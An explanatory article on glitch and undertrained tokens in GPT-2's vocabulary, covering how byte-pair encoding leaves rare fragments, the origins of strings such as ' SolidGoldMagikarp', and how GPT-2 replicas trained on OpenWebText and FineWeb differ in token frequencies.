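# Undertrained and glitch tokens in GPT-2 and its replicas

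## What are GPT-2's vocabulary, its replicas and glitch tokens?

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A program can generate writing by repeatedly picking a piece, appending it and running the model again. OpenAI published four sizes, the smallest with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest with about 1.5 billion. All four are tiny by the standards of 2026 but still heavily used. The model card for the smallest, Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, shows about ten million downloads in a single month. One person can study GPT-2's internal workings and can now also afford to retrain it.

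A few of the pieces of text in GPT-2's vocabulary cause odd failures in language models. When a user asks a model to repeat one, it may reply with a different word or an insult. Researchers call these pieces glitch tokens, and the usual explanation is that they hardly ever appeared in the model's training text. If that is right, a model's glitch tokens depend on the text it was trained on. Many people have trained their own GPT-2 with OpenAI's vocabulary but different training text, so a string that was rare in OpenAI's text may be common in theirs, or the reverse.

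### One sentence through GPT-2 small

Before GPT-2 processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which the model handles as units. A token can be anything from a single byte, such as a plain English letter, to a long string. The vocabulary is the fixed, numbered list of these tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, which OpenAI produced with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a procedure that repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of tokens into a new one.

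The example in Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a teaching notebook, is the unfinished sentence "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her". The tokenizer turns it into ten numbers: 14862, 318, 616, 25949, 11, 523, 616, 2802, 318, 607. "Alice" is token 14862 and the comma is token 11. Token 616 is " my", which is why it occurs twice. The space belongs to the token, so a word at the very start of a text and the same word after a space usually have different numbers. (The famous glitch token is, strictly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front.)

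The numbers are only labels, so the model looks up each one in a table with 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. The row for a token is its embedding, a vector whose values come entirely from training. This table holds about 38.6 million of the 124,439,808 parameters in GPT-2 small, or 31%. The model fetches the same row for both occurrences of " my", then adds a second vector that depends on position, which distinguishes the two. The results pass through twelve layers, in which the computation at each position can use information from the positions before it.

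At the end there is again a vector of 768 numbers at every position. Take the last one, above " her", and call it *h*. To turn it into a prediction, the model multiplies it with another table of 50,257 rows. The row for token *i* in that table is the token's output embedding, *u<sub>i</sub>*, and the product is a single number, the token's logit:

$$z_i = h \cdot u_i$$

A logit is a raw score. The softmax function converts all 50,257 of them into probabilities that add up to 1:

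$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of " sister" is one point higher than that of " friend", " sister" is about 2.7 times as probable. During training, the model does the same calculation at every position, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

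GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) explains that the model turns tokens into vectors with a matrix W, then multiplies the final vector by the transpose of W to score each possible next token. Row 616 therefore represents " my" in the input and is also used to compute the score, or logit, of " my" as the next token. A model with untied embeddings uses separate rows for these. Tying matters more for a token that never occurs in the training text than for common tokens, because no training input uses its row, yet the row still produces a logit at every prediction.

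### How SolidGoldMagikarp came to light

In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were developing a way to find prompts that make a language model produce a chosen output. They grouped token embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every vector to the nearest of several centres, then looked up the token closest to each centre, expecting it to represent the cluster. Over many runs, they kept finding the same few strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (an internet username), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave back "distribute" in place of " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" in place of " TheNitromeFan". When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat such strings, its responses were even stranger. It replied that it could not hear, spelled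 out unrelated words letter by letter, or said "You are a banana." They then tested all 50,257 tokens with similar prompts, followed up the failures with ChatGPT, and ended with 374 problem tokens. They judged about 133 of these truly weird and the other 241 merely confused, like "ysics", which came back as "physics".

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits the pair with the first systematic documentation of glitch tokens. The embeddings they studied came from GPT-2 and from GPT-J, a larger model by the volunteer research group EleutherAI, while the banana example came from GPT-3. These models share a vocabulary, so token numbers carry over from one to the next, but the vectors and behaviour may not.

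### Undertrained is not the same as glitchy

Undertrained tokens and glitch tokens are different, though they tend to get the same name. A token is undertrained if it had few or no exposures in training. Each occurrence in the training text is one exposure, and it counts again every time the training run reuses the text. A token is a glitch token if the model behaves abnormally when the token appears in a prompt, for instance by failing to repeat it.

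Papers define glitch tokens differently. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), which searched two dozen models for them, defines them in its abstract as tokens nearly or entirely absent from training. The body of the paper switches to the term "under-trained" and reserves "untrained" for tokens with clear signs of never having occurred in training. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines them by behaviour alone, as tokens that the model fails to repeat, fails to spell or fails to count the characters in. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024), a study of 7,895 glitch tokens, had earlier added the spelling and counting tasks to the older repetition test.

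The number of tokens counted depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues ran their three tests on every entry in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 22,026 of 128,256 tokens (17%) failed at least one. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556, or 0.4%. They tested only the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained, and counted a token only if the model gave it less than a 1% chance in prompts designed to make the model repeat it. Many of the 22,026 are probably well-trained tokens that fail because the tasks are hard, since it is hard to believe that Meta's training text almost entirely lacked a sixth of Meta's own vocabulary. The model receives a vector for each token, not its letters, so training on text that contains a token may not be enough to teach the model what it needs for spelling and counting.

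A glitch can also produce a wrong answer rather than an insult. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a question about "fortawesome", which is a single token, gets an answer about a game of building forts. With a space in the middle of the word, the same question gets the right answer, about a library of icons. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem has continued beyond the vocabulary in which Rumbelow and Watkins found it.

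Underexposure is still the leading explanation for the stranger failures, but it can be tested only if "undertrained" and "glitch" mean different things. Whether a token is undertrained or a glitch token also depends on the model. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a problem token in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2. They did not confirm it in GPT-2, although the string is the same in all three models.

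### The replicas

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights, meaning its trained parameters, but not WebText, the text it was trained on, so nobody outside OpenAI can count how often a given token occurs in that text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, describe WebText as millions of web pages. It came to 40 GB. OpenAI also did not disclose how long it trained GPT-2, and outsiders' guesses at the total number of training tokens differ by a factor of four. The maker of one replica puts it at about 100 billion, while Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, calculates 419 billion from a second-hand figure of 800,000 training steps.

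People who wanted a GPT-2 with known training text had to train one themselves. A replica here means a model with GPT-2's architecture and vocabulary that someone other than OpenAI trained from scratch. The early replicas used OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText. The researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote nanoGPT, a compact training program. The guide *reproducing gpt2* gives nanoGPT's training set as 9,035,582,198 tokens and its training time as about four days on eight A100 graphics processors.

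Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) trained five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium on OpenWebText. Copies of the same size differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters. The small copies are named Alias (seed 21), Battlestar (49), Caprica (81), Darkmatter (343) and Expanse (777) in the documentation of *Mistral*, the group's training code. They are useful for studying single tokens because a given token should appear nearly equally often in the training of all five. If a token glitches in Alias but not in Caprica, the corpus is unlikely to be the reason. The seed does have a large effect on the models' internals. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared individual neurons across the five seeds and found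 that only 1–5% had a close counterpart in the other copies.

Later replicas mostly use FineWeb, a huge collection of filtered web text from Hugging Face, or FineWeb-Edu, a selection of its more educational pages. Karpathy's llm.c, a training program written in C, made training replicas cheap. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reported a full run on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb for $20. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, compares 14 home-made models with OpenAI's.

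The table covers only the small size. "Tied (by size)" marks models for which no source mentions tying but the parameter count shows it. A tied GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, while an untied one has about 163 million because it has a second embedding table of 38.6 million.

| Model | Corpus | Training tokens | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | WebText | undisclosed | tied |
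| nanoGPT's GPT-2 | OpenWebText | total not given; corpus of 9.0 billion | tied (by size) |
| Stanford CRFM, five seeds | OpenWebText | about 210 billion (estimate) | tied (by size) |
| llm.c's GPT-2 | FineWeb | 10 billion | tied (by size) |
| *gpt2-124m-fineweb-mojo* | FineWeb | 10.3 billion | tied (by size) |
| *gpt2-small-fineweb-edu-10b* | FineWeb-Edu | 10 billion | tied |
| *gpt2-124m-fineweb* | FineWeb-Edu | 7.3 billion | tied |
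| Thomas, first models | FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu | about 3.2 billion | untied |

The Stanford estimate assumes 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the batch size in a tutorial log from Stanford, over the 400,000 steps that the group reports, but the logs of the released runs may differ. The model that bardiaegz published as *gpt2-124m-fineweb* was trained on FineWeb-Edu, despite its name. Its embedding matrix was padded to 50,304 rows because graphics processors work faster with that number, and the 47 extra rows did not represent any text during the original training. ulmentflam used the same padding in *GPT-2 124M, trained from scratch on FineWeb (llm.mojo)*.

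Thomas deliberately left the embeddings untied, following a textbook's advice. The model has 163,009,536 parameters, which is GPT-2 small plus a second embedding table, minus 27,648 bias terms that Thomas also dropped. Parameter counts can be misleading, however. Gurnee and colleagues list the small Stanford models at 160 million parameters, while Stanford lists them at 124 million, probably because Gurnee and colleagues' software stores the shared embedding table twice.

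The replicas differ greatly in how often they repeated their training text, which the column of training tokens doesn't show. If the estimate for the Stanford models is right, they went through OpenWebText about 23 times, so a string that occurs ten times in the corpus would have appeared about 230 times in training. The FineWeb replicas made at most one pass, so a string that occurs ten times in their corpus appeared at most ten times. A token can therefore be undertrained in one replica and reasonably well trained in another even when it is equally frequent in both corpora.

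The choice of corpus affects results even on coarse tests. *gpt2-small-fineweb-edu-10b*, by submarat, reports that the FineWeb-Edu replica scores higher than OpenAI's model on a set of easy science questions (43.5% to 39.6%) but much lower on predicting the last words of passages from novels (18.8% to 30.9%). Educational web pages contain little fiction, which may explain the lower score. Similar average performance also doesn't mean that two models are interchangeable. Three of the models in Thomas's comparison predict the test text better than OpenAI's GPT-2 small, but all three score lower at following instructions after the same kind of further training.

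GPT-J and Phi-2 often come up in discussions of glitch tokens and share GPT-2's vocabulary, but they are not replicas. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and Phi-2 has 2.7 billion, both have untied embeddings, and each trained on text unlike WebText. When one of them fails on a token that GPT-2 can repeat, any of those differences might be responsible. *mrinaal-124m-base* is closer to GPT-2 small, matching its size, vocabulary and tied embeddings, but it has newer components, so it falls outside the definition too. Pythia's vocabulary is easy to confuse with GPT-2's because the two are almost exactly the same length, but EleutherAI, which also made GPT-J, built Pythia's from different text, and the same token number can stand for a different string.

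## Why does the vocabulary contain strings that training text hardly contains?

OpenAI fixed GPT-2's vocabulary before training the model, by running byte-pair encoding (BPE) on text that it has never published. BPE adds a string because it is frequent at that point in the process, and never removes it. A token can therefore end up rare if its string was common in the tokenizer's text but is missing from the model's training text. It can also end up rare, even in the tokenizer's text, if later merges make nearly all of its occurrences part of longer tokens.

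### How BPE builds a vocabulary

The procedure, as Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, describe it, has five steps:

1. Split the text into words. No merge may cross the boundary between two words.
2. Break every word into single bytes, which form the starting vocabulary.
3. Count all pairs of neighbouring tokens in the whole text and find the most frequent pair.
4. Join that pair into a new token wherever it occurs, add the token to the vocabulary and add the merge to an ordered list.
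5. Go back to step 3 until the vocabulary has the planned size.

To encode new text, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the merges in the order of the list. In GPT-2, a "word" is a run of letters, digits or punctuation, usually with the space in front of it, so a token never mixes letters with digits. The 256 single bytes have the numbers 0 to 255. The 50,000 merged tokens follow in the order BPE made them, so a higher number means a later merge. The last number, 50256, marks the end of a text.

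The vocabulary starts with 256 single-byte tokens, and some of these are dead. UTF-8, the standard encoding of web text, uses only 243 of the 256 byte values, as Land and Bartolo note, so 13 of these tokens can never occur in valid text. Others are control characters, which web pages hardly ever contain. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) lists 141 candidate weird tokens, 24 of them control characters.

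A toy text shows how merging leaves rare tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the text consists of "karp" ten times, "arm" five times and "harp" once. Its six different letters get the numbers 0 to 5.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | New token | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | k·a·r·p ×10, a·r·m ×5, h·a·r·p ×1 |
| 1 | a + r (16 times) | ar (number 6) | k·ar·p ×10, ar·m ×5, h·ar·p ×1 |
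| 2 | ar + p (11 times) | arp (number 7) | k·arp ×10, ar·m ×5, h·arp ×1 |
| 3 | k + arp (10 times) | karp (number 8) | karp ×10, ar·m ×5, h·arp ×1 |

When BPE created the token "arp", the string occurred 11 times. The next merge created "karp", which replaced ten of those occurrences, so a model trained on this text would encounter the token "arp" only once, in "harp". The token stays in the vocabulary, and the tokenizer still forms it as an intermediate step whenever it builds "karp". The token "ar" still occurs in "arm", but a fourth merge would create the token "arm" and leave "ar" with no occurrences.

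Lian, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffold-BPE*, call such leftovers scaffold tokens. Their example is "zona", which BPE needs to build "Arizona" but which hardly occurs elsewhere. The fragment "ing" is not a scaffold token, because it is still used in many words, such as "connecting", that have no token of their own. By their criterion, about 6% of a 32,000-token vocabulary is scaffold tokens.

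Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measure the effect with a ratio:

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

Here *F*<sub>1</sub> is how often the finished tokenizer produces the token, and *F*<sub>2</sub> is how often it produces longer tokens built from it. In the toy text, "arp" scores 1/11, or 0.09, and "ar" scores 5/16, or 0.31. A low ratio alone would also catch useful pieces such as "re", so the token must also have little variety in its neighbours on at least one side. In six widely used tokenizers, between 4% and 10% of the English tokens met both conditions. These percentages are rough, because the cut-offs are a matter of choice and differ between types of tokenizer, but they show that vocabularies much newer than GPT-2's still contain many leftover tokens.

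### What GPT-2's token numbers reveal

In the toy example, "arp" and "karp" have consecutive numbers. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out the same pattern in GPT-2's glitch tokens.

| Fragment | Longer token | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| " TheNitrome" (42089) | " TheNitromeFan" (42090) | 1 |
| "oreAndOnline" (40240) | "InstoreAndOnline" (40241) | 1 |
| "embedreportprint" (30898) | "cloneembedreportprint" (30899) | 1 |
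| "oreAnd" (40219) | "oreAndOnline" (40240) | 21 |
| "GoldMagikarp" (42202) | " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43453) | 1,251 |
| " practition" (17629) | " practitioners" (24068) | 6,439 |

A small gap betrays a fragment because BPE works through the pairs in order of frequency. Write *f<sub>n</sub>* for the count of the winning pair at merge *n*. This count can never rise from one merge to the next, since a pair that includes a new token cannot be more frequent than the token. A fragment made at merge *m* starts with *f<sub>m</sub>* occurrences. If merge *n* later joins it to something else, that merge uses up *f<sub>n</sub>* of them, so

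$$\text{occurrences left} \le f_m - f_n$$

In the toy text this gives 11 − 10 = 1. When *m* and *n* are neighbours far down the list, the two counts are almost equal, so the difference is close to zero. Sun and colleagues give an example from the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models. Token 115135 is the four-character Chinese idiom 莫名其妙, and token 115134 is its first three characters, which nobody writes on their own.

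We can estimate how much *f* falls per step in GPT-2 from a garbled string, "ÃÂ". GPT-2 has tokens for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 repeats of it, numbered 5815, 9364, 14827, 23090 and 35496. In a very long run of repeats, each merge joins the tokens in pairs, halving their number, so the next merge has half the count. If most of the repeats were in long runs, *f* halved between each of these token numbers and the next. Near number 42,000, a single step would then lower *f* by about 0.004%, and 1,251 steps would lower it by about 5%.

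On that estimate, " TheNitrome" practically never occurred in the tokenizer's text without "Fan" after it, while about one "GoldMagikarp" in twenty occurred outside " SolidGoldMagikarp". A likely reason is that " SolidGoldMagikarp" begins with a space, so it can't match the name after the slash in "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", the way Reddit writes a username. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* shows that the tokenizer splits that string into "u", "/", "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The post suggests instead that the tokenizer came across more of this user's posts later on, but that can't be right if OpenAI used standard BPE, which counts the whole text before every merge. The extra occurrences of "oreAnd" come from function names in program code, such as "IgnoreAndReturn".

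A fragment can be rare despite a wide gap, as " practition" shows. Rumbelow and Watkins could not explain how this non-word got into the vocabulary. Its occurrences are divided between two longer tokens, " practitioners" (24068) and " practitioner" (32110). By the same estimate, these accounted for about 61% and 39% of the count with which " practition" started, so almost no occurrences were left for the fragment itself.

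The token " practition" appears only 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly because of misspellings, stray line breaks and the odd " practitioning", while the two full words appear some 24,600 times. The misspelling " practitionerr" becomes " practition" plus "err". The post's author was puzzled by this, having expected the tokenizer to take the longest match. The tokenizer instead follows the order of the merge list, where "err" (8056) comes long before " practitioner". The later vocabularies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o contain the same three tokens, so this leftover has little to do with any peculiarity of OpenAI's text in 2019.

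### Where the strange strings came from

Usernames are the best-known group. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, reported finding TheNitromeFan, SolidGoldMagikarp, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida together on a GitHub page. The page belongs to a bot that updates the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one comment at a time. Willison tentatively links " davidjl" to davidjl123, the forum's top counter with 163,477 posts, whose name is also on the GitHub page. The token stops before "123" because GPT-2's tokenizer never puts letters and digits in the same token.

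There is little doubt about who these people are, but it is less clear how their names reached the tokenizer. A typical counting comment is only a number, so OpenAI's text must have included the bylines, the leaderboard or something similar. The evidence is weaker for " petertodd" and " gmaxwell", which match the handles of two Bitcoin developers. The developer who uses the handle gmaxwell joined the discussion and offered what he called a wild guess that the tokenizer's text had included abusive comments about the pair, which OpenAI later filtered out. Nobody has confirmed this.

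Many of the code-like strings come from video games. Tokens 30208 to 30213 are " externalTo", " unfocusedRange", " guiActiveUnfocused", " guiIcon", " externalToEVA" and " externalToEVAOnly". Four of these are field names in the saved games of Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight simulator. The other two, " externalTo" and " externalToEVA", are fragments of " externalToEVAOnly". A saved game repeats the same fields for each part of a rocket, so their counts are nearly equal and BPE adds them to the vocabulary one after another. "ForgeModLoader" is part of Forge, a framework for modifying Minecraft, and a commenter recalled log files whose names begin with that string. The creator of TPPStreamerBot also commented that the bot copied a streamer's chat messages from Twitch Plays Pokémon into a Reddit feed. The product or person behind each of these strings is certain, but the actual files are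 unknown. Nobody has found a convincing source for "?????-?????-" (31666).

The tokens "quickShip" (39752), "quickShipAvailable" (39753), "isSpecialOrderable" (39755), "inventoryQuantity" (39756) and "channelAvailability" (39757) come from the hidden code of online shop pages. This origin is well established, because they appeared together, along with "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", in the code of a page selling a dress. One commenter named the shop as David's Bridal, a wedding-dress retailer, which is plausible, but other shops may have used the same template.

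The "ÃÂ" runs appear when software reads text in the wrong encoding. One program stores an accented letter as two bytes, another reads each byte as a separate character, and each repetition of the mistake can double the length. This fault is common on the web, but it rarely produces runs long enough to justify a 64-character token. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that every instance of that token in OpenWebText comes from archive.org, where one page has about 200,000 such characters. This source is well established for OpenWebText. The text OpenAI used to build its tokenizer may well have contained the same pages, but nobody outside the company can check.

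### How one document can create a token

BPE counts how often a string occurs, regardless of how many documents contain it. In the toy example, the result is the same whether ten people each typed "karp" once or one person typed it ten times. A string that a single log file or page template repeats thousands of times can therefore enter the vocabulary before a word that thousands of people use occasionally.

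StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models from the open research project BigCode, is the confirmed case, because BigCode published the tokenizer's training data. Land and Bartolo traced several of its undertrained tokens to single documents. Several very long tokens came from a document that demonstrates Java's maximum variable name length by repeating a long string of run-together Latin filler text. "BjKPZFq" came from a document full of encoded data, and "Ostschwizertütsch" and other tokens related to Swiss German came from a file of word game solutions sorted by dialect.

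If the developers remove that one document, or don't sample it when they assemble the model's training text, the token may never appear in that text. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count. With such a limit, "karp" would need to appear in many documents to become a token.

GPT-2's game fields and garbled characters look like the same thing, since both are repetitive and come from a narrow range of sources. Without the text OpenAI used to train the tokenizer, this remains an inference from their resemblance.

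### Filtered text or leftover fragments?

Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that OpenAI built the tokenizer on raw web text but trained the models on a more carefully selected collection that left out the shop code, game logs and Reddit threads. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* questions whether exclusion from training explains most glitch tokens, and emphasizes merge fragments instead.

The tokens " practition", " TheNitrome" and "oreAndOnline" are fragments that longer tokens absorb, so they would be rare even if OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on exactly the text it used for the tokenizer. This doesn't explain " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" or "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which are not fragments of longer tokens. " TheNitromeFan", a Reddit username, is token 42090 and " fundamentalist" is token 42277, so by the estimate above their counts in the tokenizer's text differed by less than 1% at the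 time of merging. OpenWebText contains " fundamentalist" but not " TheNitromeFan". If WebText was similar, GPT-2's training text must have differed from the tokenizer's.

That difference need not be the result of deliberate filtering. OpenAI may have used another sample of the web, or an earlier version of its collection. The merge list offers a way to investigate. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that such a list records both the order of the merges and the two parts of each new token, and so reveals more about the tokenizer's text than the bare vocabulary does. Hayase and colleagues turned this into a method for estimating the mixture of texts behind a tokenizer. They take sample text from each category, such as books or web pages, and apply the first *t* − 1 merges to it. The pair that the real tokenizer merged next, *m<sub>t</sub>*, must have been at least as frequent in the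 unknown mixture as any other pair *p*:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_i(m_t) \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_i(p)$$

Here *α<sub>i</sub>* is the share of category *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the count of a pair in that category's sample. Every merge adds many such inequalities, and a solver computes the shares that violate them least.

The method estimated that the training data for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1% English, with 83.6% of the data from the web and 15.4% from books. The share from books is surprising because OpenAI did not deliberately include books in WebText. Hayase and colleagues suspect that WebText contained more books than OpenAI realised, but training the tokenizer partly on other text would give the same result. On test tokenizers with known mixtures of five such categories, the method was typically off by little more than one percentage point, so the 15% is probably not noise. However,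 the method is much less accurate when its samples differ in style from the real training text. It also has no category for Reddit bylines, game saves or shop templates, so it cannot show whether OpenAI removed those.

Some of this material did reach GPT-2's training data. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that when GPT-2 was prompted with "assetsadobe", it nearly always continued with the address of an image on the Nature Conservancy's website. GPT-2 could hardly have produced that address without being trained on it. So OpenAI cannot have removed every odd source completely, and a token's strange appearance is poor evidence that it was absent from the training data.

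A difference between the two texts, whatever its cause, better explains the tokens at the end of a chain, such as " TheNitromeFan". Merging alone is enough to explain the fragments. The two kinds should therefore behave differently in a replica. The token " practition" should be rare in any ordinary English corpus, because the string appears almost entirely within "practitioner". " TheNitromeFan" will be rare in one corpus and common in another, depending on whether the web crawl included the parts of Reddit where it appears.

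## Which tokens are rare or absent in WebText, OpenWebText and FineWeb?

Most replicas train on OpenWebText, FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu, and the choice of dataset determines which of GPT-2's tokens appear in their training data. Of these datasets, only OpenWebText has a published survey of rare tokens. OpenWebText contains neither " SolidGoldMagikarp" nor " TheNitromeFan". Outsiders have only a count for one string and a small sample of documents from OpenAI's WebText. Nobody appears to have published a token count for FineWeb, but its filters are public. Some of them exclude particular strings, and one probably removes the ordinary token " JavaScript".

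### How WebText and OpenWebText came from Reddit links

Radford and colleagues built WebText from the pages behind 45 million outbound Reddit links with at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes). A Reddit comment thread is not an outbound link, so the username of someone who counts on r/counting would normally enter WebText only if another website mentioned it. The version used for GPT-2 has no links from after December 2017.

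OpenAI extracted the text with Dragnet and Newspaper, two programs designed to extract a page's main text without menus, advertisements and code. It then removed Wikipedia, because many test sets draw on it. It also removed duplicates and applied some "heuristic based cleaning", but did not describe how it did either. According to *WebText Background*, in the documentation of the later imitation OpenWebText2, this cleaning removed non-English pages. Slightly over 8 million documents remained.

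Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues had to guess at the missing steps when they made OpenWebText. *OpenGPT-2* reports that they tried several times to get clarification from OpenAI, without success. They took links with more than 3 upvotes from a public archive of Reddit, skipping Wikipedia, videos, PDFs and style sheets. They extracted the text with Newspaper and kept the pages that a language classifier recognised as English. They then removed documents whose sequences of five words were more than 50% similar to another's, and finally dropped those with fewer than 128 tokens. The result has 8,013,769 documents, almost exactly as many as WebText, but not all the same ones.

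Each step affects different tokens. Extraction removes hidden page code, including strings such as the shop token "quickShipAvailable". The English filter makes Japanese and Russian tokens rarer, and deduplication does the same to strings from page templates. The minimum length removes captions, error messages and other short texts. These are probably more common in WebText, since OpenAI's released sample includes documents of only 40 tokens.

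### How FineWeb selects its text

FineWeb has no connection with Reddit. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from 96 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a public archive, and processed them in six steps:

1. Extract the main text from each page's HTML with a program called trafilatura.
2. Drop adult sites, pages with an English score below 0.65, and pages that fail the rules of an older corpus, MassiveText, on length, common words and repetition.
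3. Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot.
4. Apply the rules of C4, another older web corpus, except for one.
5. Drop documents that look like lists or repeat themselves.
6. Anonymize email addresses and public IP addresses.

The C4 rules have the most effect on single tokens. They drop any document that contains a curly bracket ("{"), which removes most raw program code and removed 2.8% of the tokens in a test on one snapshot. They also drop every document that contains "lorem ipsum", every line that mentions "javascript", and every line about terms of use or cookie policies. Each of these three rules removed less than 0.5% of the tokens. Penedo and colleagues left out the rule that deletes all lines without final punctuation, which would have removed about 30%.

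FineWeb instead uses three milder rules. They remove a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they remove about 22% of the tokens. Logs, leaderboards and product lists are the most likely to be removed.

FineWeb's deduplication is more lenient than OpenWebText's. Each document gets 112 hash values, numbers computed from its five-word sequences, in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one group. If *s* is the share of sequences that the two have in common, each value agrees with probability *s*, so the chance of a match is

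$$P(s) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

FineWeb's deduplication has a 77% chance of matching two documents that are 75% similar, but only a 5% chance if they are 50% similar. Two product pages that share half their text would therefore usually both survive in FineWeb, while OpenWebText is meant to drop one of them if their similarity exceeds 50%. FineWeb can also contain the same page many times, once from each snapshot. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all snapshots, but in the old snapshot they examined, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists. Aggressive deduplication can therefore raise the share of odd strings in a corpus.

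FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, with a prompt that focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They then trained a small classifier to predict these scores and kept pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. The filtering raised the share of pages on teaching, history, culture and politics, and lowered the share on business, entertainment, travel and real estate.

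| | WebText | OpenWebText | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reddit links, at least 3 karma | Reddit links, more than 3 upvotes | 96 Common Crawl snapshots |
| Wikipedia | removed | removed | no rule against it |
| Extraction | Dragnet and Newspaper | Newspaper | trafilatura |
| Duplicates | method undisclosed | over 50% similar, whole corpus | about 75% similar, within a snapshot |
| Rules on code | none known | skips links to style sheets | no "{", no line with "javascript" |
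| Size | 40 GB | 40 GB | 15 trillion tokens |

### A census of OpenWebText

Lao Mein's *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* ran GPT-2's tokenizer over all of OpenWebText and recorded which of its 20,610 files contained each token. Each file is a compressed archive, averaging about 390 documents and 440,000 tokens. For some tokens, the post also gives the number of occurrences in each file. The totals below are sums of those counts.

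| Token | Archives | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43453) | 0 | 0 |
| " TheNitromeFan" (42090) | 0 | 0 |
| "EStreamFrame" (43177) | 0 | 0 |
| "ÛÛ" (48396) | 3 | 1,143 |
| "catentry" (39165) | 4 | 456 |
| "UCHIJ" (39253) | 5 | 880 |
| " practition" (17629) | 13 | 13 |
| "@#&" (48193) | 25 | 3,331 |
| "ÃÂ" repeated 32 times (35496) | 26 | 9,468 |
| " petertodd" (37444) | 29 | not given |
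| ".[" (3693) | 20,604 | not given |

This census counts the archives that contain each token. A token with a count of zero never occurs. Any other count is only a minimum for the token's number of occurrences, because an archive counts once whether it contains the token one time or a thousand times.

How common the token "@#&" appears depends heavily on whether we count archives or occurrences. It is found in 25 archives. In 24 of them it occurs between one and four times, in censored swear words such as "f@#&ing". In the other it occurs 3,299 times, apparently in a script for ComputerCraft, a Minecraft add-on that lets players program computers inside the game. As a result, "@#&" is about twice as common as " practition" when counted by archives but 256 times as common when counted by occurrences.

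Most known glitch tokens are rare in OpenWebText. An exception is ".[", which is on the published lists but appears in nearly every OpenWebText archive, since it occurs wherever a sentence ends just before a reference number in square brackets. Lao Mein attributes most of these occurrences to Wikipedia, which Gokaslan and colleagues had tried to remove from the dataset. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites would explain why some of its text remained.

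Code gets past the filters in a similar way. A token made of a backslash and a hyphen (41441) is in 645 archives. Lao Mein gives the example of a block of scrambled JavaScript, apparently for detecting mobile phones, that appears in the middle of many different articles. The extractor wrongly kept it as text, and deduplication couldn't remove it because it compares whole documents and the articles around the script were different. Some Japanese also remains. The token "ーン" (31708), a common ending in English words transliterated into Japanese, is in 635 archives.

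*Dataset Card for OpenWebText n-grams* gives actual counts, such as 112,424 occurrences of the token "~". But the dataset covers only the 246,000 most common sequences of one to six tokens, so it is of little use for rare tokens.

### Control characters, tabs and carriage returns

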